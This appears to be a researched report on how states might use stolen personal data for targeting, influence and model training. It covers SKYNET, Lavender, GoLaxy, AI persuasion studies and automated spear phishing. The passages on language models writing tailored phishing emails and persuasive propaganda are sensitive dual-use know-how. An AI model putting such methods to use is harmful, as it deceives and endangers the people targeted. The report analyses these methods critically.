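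The analysts knew the phones of only seven couriers. They trained a model on six of these and a random sample of 100,000 other phones, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. The best method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When the analysts set it to find half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. They then trained it on additional phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

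In a population of 55 million, a false positive rate of 0.18% means 99,000 false positives, and even 0.008% means 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers were in the data. If there were 100, the better model would have flagged about 4,450 phones, of which 50, or about 1%, belonged to couriers.

Those error rates are also unreliable. Half of seven couriers is only three or four phones, so one different result would have changed the rate noticeably. The couriers all served the same leadership and may have behaved alike, in which case finding a seventh is weak evidence that the method would find couriers from another network. The phones taken from intelligence reports were not a random sample either, because the analysts had kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, told Ars Technica that the NSA's approach was "ridiculously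 optimistic".

The analysts also ranked all 55 million phones and looked at the top 500. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But the model was still far from identifying anybody reliably, since the other 479 phones may have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to truck drivers, and a phone that the agency already monitored did not necessarily belong to a terrorist.

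The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. In its slides, the NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, so he had innocent reasons to travel like a courier. SKYNET did not discover him, because he was already on an American terrorist watch list. The analysts seem to have taken his high score as a sign that the method worked.

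Monitoring Zaidan's phone might well have led to real couriers. Bin Laden worried in 2010 that someone might be tracking journalists, Zaidan in particular. But killing the owner of the top-scoring phone would have killed a reporter. Nothing in the slides connects the scores to any drone strike, though Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET may have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in such strikes. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not refer to this program.

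### Lavender

The most serious reported use of such scores is in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely almost every resident was to be a militant. The system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

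Officers told the magazine that staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, and found 90% correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

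If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. That would be a false-positive rate of about 0.16% among Gaza's residents who were not militants, close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. The list was far more accurate than SKYNET's because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were among the phones SKYNET searched. Some 33,000 militants would be 1.4% of Gaza's population, whereas 100 couriers would be one in 550,000 phones.

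The true error rate was probably higher than 10%. That figure came from one sample, and the score at which someone became a target kept changing. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The evidence against people added this way was weaker, so a larger share of them were presumably innocent. The officer said a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. Another source said some civil defence workers had been in the training data, which would have led the system to treat people who communicated in similar ways as militants.

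Lavender flagged some people by mistake because they shared a name and nickname with a militant, or used a phone that a militant had once owned. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones and alerted the army when a target came home. If a militant had given his phone to a brother, the bomb could hit the brother's house. The error rate also leaves out civilians killed alongside a target. Two of the officers said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

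The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine every target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

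The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what an army officer had said the year before. In a February 2023 presentation examined by Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Unit 8200 has reportedly also trained a language model on intercepted conversations.

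The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a list of known cases and a large group of people whose status nobody has checked. This method suits problems where confirmed examples are scarce, but without people confirmed to be innocent, it is hard to measure how often the model is wrong. The public evidence that the scoring tool existed is stronger than the evidence for the claim about 20-second checks, which depends on the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully test such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

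The United States acquired SKYNET's data from phone networks, and Israel collected Lavender's through mass surveillance of a territory whose communications it largely controls. Neither system is known to have relied on files like those stolen from Equifax or Marriott. Both systems are still relevant to the thefts from phone carriers, because call records are the same kind of data whether a state intercepts or steals them. To build something comparable from the data Salt Typhoon stole, China would need much wider and longer coverage of American phones than officials have confirmed.

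### What China is known to have built

The best evidence of Chinese interest in such systems comes from the MSS's dealings with its contractors. During the pandemic, MSS officers complained that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were not good enough for tracking foreign diplomats, soldiers and spies. They asked for an AI program that would instantly compile a dossier on every person of interest there from number plates, phone data, contacts and camera footage. The dossiers would help the officers choose targets and find their weaknesses, according to internal memos obtained by The New York Times (*Chinese Spy Agency Rising to Challenge the C.I.A*, 2023).

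The memos are good evidence that the ministry wanted such a system, but the claim that it now has one comes from unnamed US officials and an unnamed person with knowledge of the deal. The data in the memos came from surveillance inside China, and The New York Times did not report that the system uses stolen American files. Adding those files would be an obvious step, since they could supply information about debts and relatives that street cameras can't record.

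The base-rate problem is also much smaller in an embassy district. If 2,000 foreigners work there and 100 are intelligence officers, the base rate is 5%. The weaker of the two tests in the earlier example caught 90% of officers and wrongly flagged 1% of others. Here it would flag 109 people, 90 of them officers, so 83% of its flags would be correct even without a second source.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese authorities have detained in large numbers. The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officers when someone on their list was travelling. Another banned user wanted plans and promotional material for a tool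 to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content.

OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built either tool. The travel tool might not need AI, because checking a booking against a list of names is a database lookup. China's police already have access to domestic bookings, so they would not need to steal them. Stolen airline or hotel records could extend the same search to Uyghurs abroad, but OpenAI did not describe this as part of the proposal.

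OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case from practice. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit internal status reports, which described using AI to monitor and profile critics at home and abroad. According to one report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't verify this. If it is true, the profiling runs on machines that no AI company can monitor, and OpenAI's bans reveal only the users who also sought help from an American chatbot.

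OpenAI (2026) reported in June that it had banned another group of accounts, whose users wrote like Chinese public security staff and wanted help designing social media monitoring systems. Police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract in 2025 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", according to Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*. A leaked database exposed a platform for tracking foreigners, though NTD's *Leaked Database Exposes China’s Surveillance on Foreigners* said it was unclear whether the platform was in full use or still being tested.

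Contracts and proposals can exaggerate what works, because sellers have every reason to promise more than their software can do. Vivian Wang's *China's security state sells an AI dream* describes officers from across China gathering in a Beijing hotel ballroom where companies promoted AI for policing. The political scientist Minxin Pei disputes the widespread impression that the Chinese state relies mostly on advanced technology to watch its people, and stresses the work of its secret police. Nobody has published error rates for any of the Chinese systems, so they can't be compared with SKYNET or Lavender.

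### Which uses can tolerate errors

Whether a list is accurate enough depends on what its owner plans to do with it. Acting on a name is worthwhile to an intelligence service when:

chance the name is right > cost of a mistake / (cost of a mistake + gain from being right)

If finding a real officer is worth 99 times as much as the time wasted on an innocent person's file, the service should read every file with more than a 1% chance of belonging to an officer. The list that was 4.7% correct is well above that threshold. If arresting the wrong person does as much harm as arresting the right one does good, the chance has to exceed 50%, and only the list from two independent sources meets that threshold.

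Mistakes matter least when a state uses the data to watch people. A traveller whom Chinese agents follow from an African airport by mistake may never notice. Unnoticed mistakes also limit what the CIA case can show about accuracy. American officials learned of the officers whom China had correctly identified, but they could not count the business travellers whom Chinese agents might have followed by mistake.

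Approaching someone carries more risk, because the wrong person may report it. An intelligence service can reduce that risk by making the first contact look ordinary. In 2015 the US government warned its staff to be wary of strangers at airports who seemed to have a lot in common with them. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes emails drafted using accounts that probably came from China. The emails invited American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations with an apparently fake firm. The sender risks little if the recipient ignores such an email. The senders took at least one target's background from a LinkedIn page, so they did not need stolen data. There is no evidence that anyone replied.

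Joseph Lin told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that combined data can produce targeting packages for surveillance, coercion and recruitment, and called this "not a hypothetical concern". The research he cited showed that data brokers sell information about American service members. This supports his claim that the data is available, but it does not show that China has used it to recruit or coerce anyone.

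Arrest and killing need much stronger evidence about the individual than a reading list does. A wrongly detained person can sometimes be freed, but a strike on the wrong house can't be undone. Even a very low error rate therefore can't justify arrest or killing. Human Rights Watch also objects to using scores like Lavender's to choose targets because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, while the score creates a presumption of guilt from behaviour that may be entirely lawful, such as changing phones.

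The formula counts only the harms that the state recognises. A government that expects no court case, press coverage or diplomatic protest over a wrongful arrest may act on a very inaccurate list. Dissidents and minorities are most at risk, because their own police face so few consequences for a mistake. The Uyghur proposal did not define "high-risk", so the police could never have found out how often the tool was wrong.

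## Does personal data make influence and deception work better?

Once a state has chosen whom to reach, personal data could help it change thousands of people's minds, trick an employee into clicking a link, or recruit an official to answer questions for money, though it would not help equally with each. For example, a fact that makes a fake hospital bill convincing may not make an argument about taxes more persuasive.

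### Tailored arguments

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for their view on a political question, show them an argument from a language model, and ask again. To measure the effect of personal data, they give the model facts about some participants but not others, then compare the two groups.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person. Without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could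 be due to chance. Human opponents who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a person without it, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of GPT-4. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with and without the data. The paper at first reported that difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so it could have more than doubled the odds or had no effect.

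Other early results were mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate paper, describes an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4 wrote political messages using each reader's demographic and political details. These messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than generic ones.

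*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest test. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age and party. They also trained a second model to pick the reply it predicted would most persuade that person. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

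| Experiment | People | What the model knew | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographics and politics | No significant difference |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Psychological profile | Tailored messages more influential |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion, reasons for it, up to nine other facts | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |

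Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, so its margin of error is wide enough to include a gain as small as the one in the largest study. Studies also measure different outcomes, and people can like a tailored message more without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

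A third possible explanation was the format. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single written message. In two comparisons, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. But personalising the conversations in the same study added less than a point, so the format can't account for much of the difference.

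None of these experiments used debts, diagnoses or travel records. A stolen diagnosis might matter in an argument about health care. But the largest study gave its models each person's own account of why they held their opinion, which no insurance file contains. If that adds less than a point, an old address or a hotel booking would be unlikely to add much more.

Other methods worked better than using personal data. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence raised the average shift in people's views from 8.34 points to 10.60. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations, in which they had measured how far people changed their minds, to train a model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the shift produced by a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger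 model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though that may not matter to a propagandist. A state that wanted a more persuasive chatbot would learn more from paid surveys than from a stolen customer database.

### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read or talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that resembled commercial products and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. Then, for eight weeks, some of the voters used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

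After five weeks, only a third of these users had mentioned basic income or seen it mentioned in a conversation with the chatbot, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it fits talk about jobs, money and AI. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small amount. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

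The chatbot had some personal information to draw on, because the researchers had asked users of other AIs to bring over a document describing their preferences. They did not test the chatbot with and without this information, so the experiment can't show what it contributed, but it evidently wasn't enough to overcome the lack of openings.

By these figures, having the open conversation with about one person in ten would shift a group's average opinion as much as eight weeks of covert argument aimed at everyone. This assumes that the people who agreed to talk would respond like the paid participants. A foreign government does not usually control the chatbot its targets use. It can raise politics through fake accounts at any time, but people can easily ignore them.

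In the 77,000-person study, tailoring made a conversation about 5% more effective. A propagandist could gain as much by reaching 5% more people, so a stolen list of phone numbers or email addresses may be more useful than detailed knowledge of the people on it. Data can also show which people are worth reaching, such as those with many followers. The experiments don't measure that benefit because researchers assigned the participants at random.

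### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells this kind of selection. In 2025 Goldstein and Benson published 399 pages of the company's internal papers through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. A disgruntled employee had apparently leaked the papers.

The papers describe a product called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. In a presentation for senior officials, GoLaxy said that the system gathers material from eight million sources, identifies who is driving a debate, and responds to them quickly. It said that during the dispute over Hong Kong's national security law, the system had narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 main participants and 100 opinion leaders. It also said that the MSS and military intelligence were using parts of the system. The presentation is sales material, like the contractors'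 brochures described earlier, but former US officials told The New York Times, in *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence.

Other papers describe fake accounts with their own personalities. One project planned at least 100 virtual characters to chat with Taiwanese audiences in Mandarin, Hoklo and English, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab.

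The best-known detail is that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, as the New York Times reported. The newspaper also reported that all those named in the papers were Republicans. But Doublethink Lab found a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. The papers may contain two separate lists, but the repeated 117 suggests that somebody may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. The papers do not show how detailed the profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

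GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. It said its products mainly use open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. After the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website.

Benson and Goldstein called the propaganda system "operational", but others are more cautious. Former officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States, and the papers don't make clear whether it ever used GoPro to write and distribute tailored propaganda automatically. Doublethink Lab confidently linked only four social media accounts to the company. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that the known accounts are at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, with people doing much of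 the work. GoLaxy acknowledges in its own papers that creating convincing fake accounts without alerting the platforms is a bottleneck, and personal data about the audience does little to help with that.

There is little sign of an effect either. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon its lockdowns. A more recent campaign from China targeted American data centres, but it showed "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

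In *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson told The Record that the leak had changed how he saw the thefts from the Office of Personnel Management and the Starwood hotels. Officials had long supposed that China was saving the data for later use, and Benson infers that the time to use it has come. In a later paper, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write that GoLaxy builds its profiles from social media data, which it can collect without hacking anyone.

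The Taiwanese part of the database, by contrast, contains about 23 million household registration records "from closed sources", as Taipei Times (2026) reported from the papers. In October 2022, a seller calling himself OKE had offered 23,572,055 such records on a criminal forum for $5,000. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau obtained the full file and confirmed that it was real household data from before April 2018, according to a statement reproduced by Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site. The authorities suspect a Chinese man surnamed Tong of listing it for sale (Chung, in *Chinese man wanted for data leak*).

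GoLaxy could have bought or downloaded that file. But Taiwan has a little over 23 million people, so any complete copy of the register would be about this size, and the matching totals are only weak evidence that GoLaxy used this one. If it did, this would be the clearest known example of stolen data on a whole population reaching an influence contractor. Household records would help find a politician's relatives or the residents of a district, but they contain almost nothing about what would persuade those people.

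### Phishing and impersonation

A phishing email can work without changing anyone's opinions, because the recipient only has to believe briefly that it comes from a colleague or a bank. The employee whose click let hackers into Anthem presumably made that mistake. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the email for a particular person.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested automated phishing emails on 101 people. Their software searched for public information about each target, built a profile from it, and wrote and sent the email without human help.

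| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

If the four groups were about equal, each had some 25 people, so the percentages in the table represent roughly three clicks versus 13 or 14. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the exact percentages are very uncertain. The ordinary emails also differed from the personalized ones in more than the personal details. Some of the gap may come from better writing or a more plausible request, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information.

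That AI only matched the human experts matters mainly because of cost. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an attacker using language models would pay $0.25 for a generic attack and $0.34 for a fully automated tailored one. At those prices, tailoring pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a little over a third, say from 12% to about 16.5%. The prices are old, and a state with its own computers and open-weight models would have different costs, but writing a tailored email to everyone in a stolen file is no longer expensive.

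How much personal data helps an attacker depends on the target. Someone who wants to get into a large company can email ten employees and needs only one to click. If each has a 12% chance of clicking, independently of the others, there is a 72% chance that at least one does, so personal data hardly matters. It matters much more when the attacker needs one particular person, such as the administrator who holds a certain password, because it may raise the chance of success from 12% to over 50%. A single email is also less likely to attract attention than ten.

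Private facts could help more than the public ones in this experiment, because people use them to check who is writing. A simple formula shows how much a correct fact should reassure the recipient:

change in the odds that the sender is genuine = chance that the real sender knows the fact / chance that an impostor knows it

Suppose a woman gets an unexpected message about her loan and thinks it equally likely to come from her bank or a fraudster. The message gives her exact balance. Her bank knows this figure, while a fraudster would guess it perhaps once in 1,000 attempts, so she can be almost sure the message is genuine. But if hackers have copied the bank's files, the fraudster knows the balance too, and it is no longer evidence that the message came from the bank. If she hasn't heard about the theft, she will still trust it. Her employer's name would not have given her the same reassurance,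 because anyone can find it on LinkedIn.

An attacker can also learn from a stolen file what someone is expecting. A person who left hospital last week will not be surprised by a bill, and may be too embarrassed about the treatment to show a suspicious message to a colleague.

The benefit may be smaller in practice. A stranger who knows about a person's illness can alarm them instead of reassuring them. Old data can expose the fraud, as when a message mentions a loan that the target paid off years ago. An intelligence service that uses a fact recorded by only one hospital could also reveal which hospital it has hacked.

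Heiding and colleagues used public information, so their click rates can't measure how much more effective a stolen fact would make an email. To test this directly, researchers would send similar people the same email, with a private fact in some copies and a public one in others. They would need real loan or hospital records and consent from people who didn't know when the email was coming, so the experiment would be much harder to run than a survey about politics.

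### Recruiting sources online

On 18 November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned members of Parliament about Chinese nationals "using LinkedIn profiles to conduct outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). Usually a supposed headhunter or consultancy offers the target a job interview, then pays them to write reports, and the requests move towards information that isn't public. MI5 also told politicians and their staff to be wary of free trips to China and of consultancy fees in cryptocurrency (NDTV, *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn*).

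MI5 named two LinkedIn profiles that it believed belonged to "legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officials" (The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment 'headhunters' using LinkedIn*). A target who looked them up would have found recruiters with real careers. Firstpost reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure fabrication".

Some operators apparently advertise influence and deception as a service. In June 2025, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT users linked to China who had generated what looked like marketing materials. In them, the group claimed to run fake social media campaigns and "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources", according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI said the claim fitted the group's online activity, but that does not show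 that the group recruited anyone.

As with the fake consultancy emails described earlier, a recruiter can write a plausible first message from a LinkedIn page, without any stolen data. Stolen bank records might help identify people who are interested in extra income, but a recruiter who can send thousands of messages can also find some of them by offering money and seeing who replies.

Stolen records would help most when an intelligence service has to choose carefully whom to approach, perhaps because each approach requires a trained officer and risks exposure. Career records show who has access to secrets. Debts or a costly illness in the family may suggest who needs money. The MSS could use relatives in China to pressure someone. A service could combine these details into a score for each person and approach those with the highest scores first.

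Suppose 50,000 people have useful access, one in 1,000 would agree to spy, and the service can make 500 careful approaches a year. If it chooses people at random, it can expect one recruit every two years. If people with serious debts are three times as likely to agree and the service approaches only them, it can expect three recruits in the same period. These numbers are invented, but as with the travel test, a weak clue can be useful even though 997 out of 1,000 people who fit it would refuse.

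The Office of Personnel Management files cover debts, health and foreign relatives more fully than the other stolen files described earlier, but they are now more than a decade old. An intelligence service that wanted current information about debts might do better to buy it from a data broker.

The claim that anyone has used stolen files to rank people for recruitment is an inference from what the files contain and who is thought to hold them. The reports of MI5's warning mention job sites, headhunters and cover companies, not hacked records. The personnel files would help a recruiter most with people who keep their work off LinkedIn, because the recruiter can't find them by searching for a job title.

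## Is stolen personal data useful for training models?

Training AI models is the third possible use of stolen data, after targeting and influence. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without stolen records. But the approximate size and contents of the main stolen files are public, and researchers have trained models on similar data obtained lawfully.

### General language models

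Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of 150 million credit records came to 200 tokens, the whole file would contain:

150,000,000 × 200 = 30 billion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, according to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The stolen file would equal 0.2% of that training text, and training sets have grown since. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including some that represent images. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* used more than 35 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

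| Model | Year | Training tokens | Stolen file as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 36 trillion | 0.08% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | About 40 trillion | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 0.09% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | More than 35 trillion | Under 0.09% |

Luong also lists an Nvidia model with 9,000 trillion tokens, but that model learns from video, so its total is a poor comparison for text.

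A small share of the training text can still matter if it is good. The Japanese report notes that a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value substantially improved models' performance in science and mathematics. Credit records are poor training text because they all repeat the same form with different values. A model would learn the layout from the first few thousand records. The rest would teach it only which number belongs to which person, which doesn't help it answer questions about anything else.

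Developers try to remove the kind of text found in stolen personal records. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters that strip "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Korean model, describes replacing email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in text the developers collected themselves. Masking the names and numbers in a credit file in the same way would leave little except the headings.

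Ordinary text is also plentiful. According to Epoch AI, the largest models use tens of trillions of words, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions before filtering. A developer who wanted another 30 billion tokens could get them without stealing data.

The usefulness of the files from the Office of Personnel Management is harder to judge, since people wrote parts of them in their own words. If the 19.7 million applicants each wrote 5,000 tokens about their families, travels and debts, the total would be nearly 100 billion tokens, or 0.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. That text would be more varied than credit records, but it would be English prose, which developers already have more of than any other kind of text.

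These thefts are therefore very unlikely to make models much more capable in general. The arithmetic applies much less to specialised models, which can learn a narrow task from far fewer examples, or to material that nobody has put on the web.

### Private conversations

The clearest published case of a state training a language model on mass intercepted communications comes from Israel. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from Palestinians' conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had described it at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024. He said the team had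 tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held.

One source said the training text totaled 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. If all of it were speech, it would take about 11 million hours to say at 150 words a minute. The investigation did not establish how much of the text came from interception.

The army had first hoped to use an existing model, but OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model for use on the unit's offline system. According to Sayedoff, existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, and not the dialects people speak. Transcripts of phone calls and private chats in those dialects barely exist online, so the unit turned to its own recordings.

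A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they were waiting outside the school. An analyst looking for militants would ignore the call, but the source said that for training a model on a spoken dialect "it's gold". A service that wants to train such a model therefore has a reason to keep all its intercepted conversations, including dull ones it could throw away if it only wanted to look people up.

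The army wanted the model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said officers could ask such a system whether two people had ever met. The training would mainly have taught the model to understand the dialect, but it would presumably still have to search the unit's files to give a reliable answer about two named people.

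Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of a crime to build a tool that could later cast suspicion on them. He also called language models "guessing machines" whose mistakes could incriminate people. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, called the project a grave violation of Palestinians' rights. Goshen acknowledged that such models often give nonsensical answers.

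Some Israeli intelligence sources were less concerned with accuracy than with the number of arrests. Unit 8200 already used smaller models to transcribe and translate calls and to flag people who expressed anger at the occupation. The sources said these tools, along with mass surveillance, had significantly increased arrests in the West Bank, where vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone without trial.

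The army's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions because of the subject's sensitivity, saying only that any use of technology goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. The spokesperson did not deny that the model existed. +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had begun using it, and nobody has published a test of how well it works. The case shows that a capable intelligence service considered ordinary private speech worth training on.

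China would gain less from doing the same with American conversations. Podcasts, films and online forums already supply huge amounts of informal English. Companies can also collect conversations from their own users. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's exchanges with its AI assistant. A Chinese company with a chatbot popular abroad could do something similar. Hackers would also have to steal the content of conversations, whereas most of what officials say Salt Typhoon took was call records.

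Intercepted speech would help most with languages that people speak far more than they write, such as Hoklo in Taiwan. Tibetan and Uyghur also have relatively little text online, but most of their speakers live in China, where the state can listen to them without hacking a foreign network.

### Faces and voices

A face-recognition model learns to judge whether two photographs show the same person. It needs several pictures of each person, taken at different ages and in different light, but a passport or personnel file usually holds only one. The web is a better source. In 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and their partners published WebFace260M, which contains 260 million face images from the web, showing about four million people.

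Photos of foreign faces do help in training face-recognition software. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software in 2019, many American systems confused East Asian faces with each other more often than they confused white faces, while some systems developed in China did not. The systems probably differed because each had been trained mostly on local faces. A Chinese company that sells cameras to police in Africa would therefore benefit from training on African faces, although it could get them from the web or from its customers.

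Stolen photographs and fingerprints are much more useful for checking a particular traveller's identity, which takes only one good record of that person.

Voice models need recordings with transcripts to learn transcription, and several recordings of each speaker to learn to recognise voices. Volunteers have recorded speech in more than 100 languages for Common Voice, a public collection run by the Mozilla Foundation. China also has domestic sources. The USCC brief names the voice-recognition company iFlytek as one of the Chinese firms with the largest data holdings on their balance sheets. In 2019 the US restricted exports to iFlytek over allegations that its technology had helped the authorities abuse Uyghurs and other minorities. The Commission's staff think those holdings may include surveillance data, but offer no direct evidence.

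### Life histories

Bulk records look most promising for training models that predict what will happen to people. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues built the best-known example, life2vec, from Danish government registers (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023). The registers cover about six million people and record their jobs, pay, addresses and hospital visits to the day.

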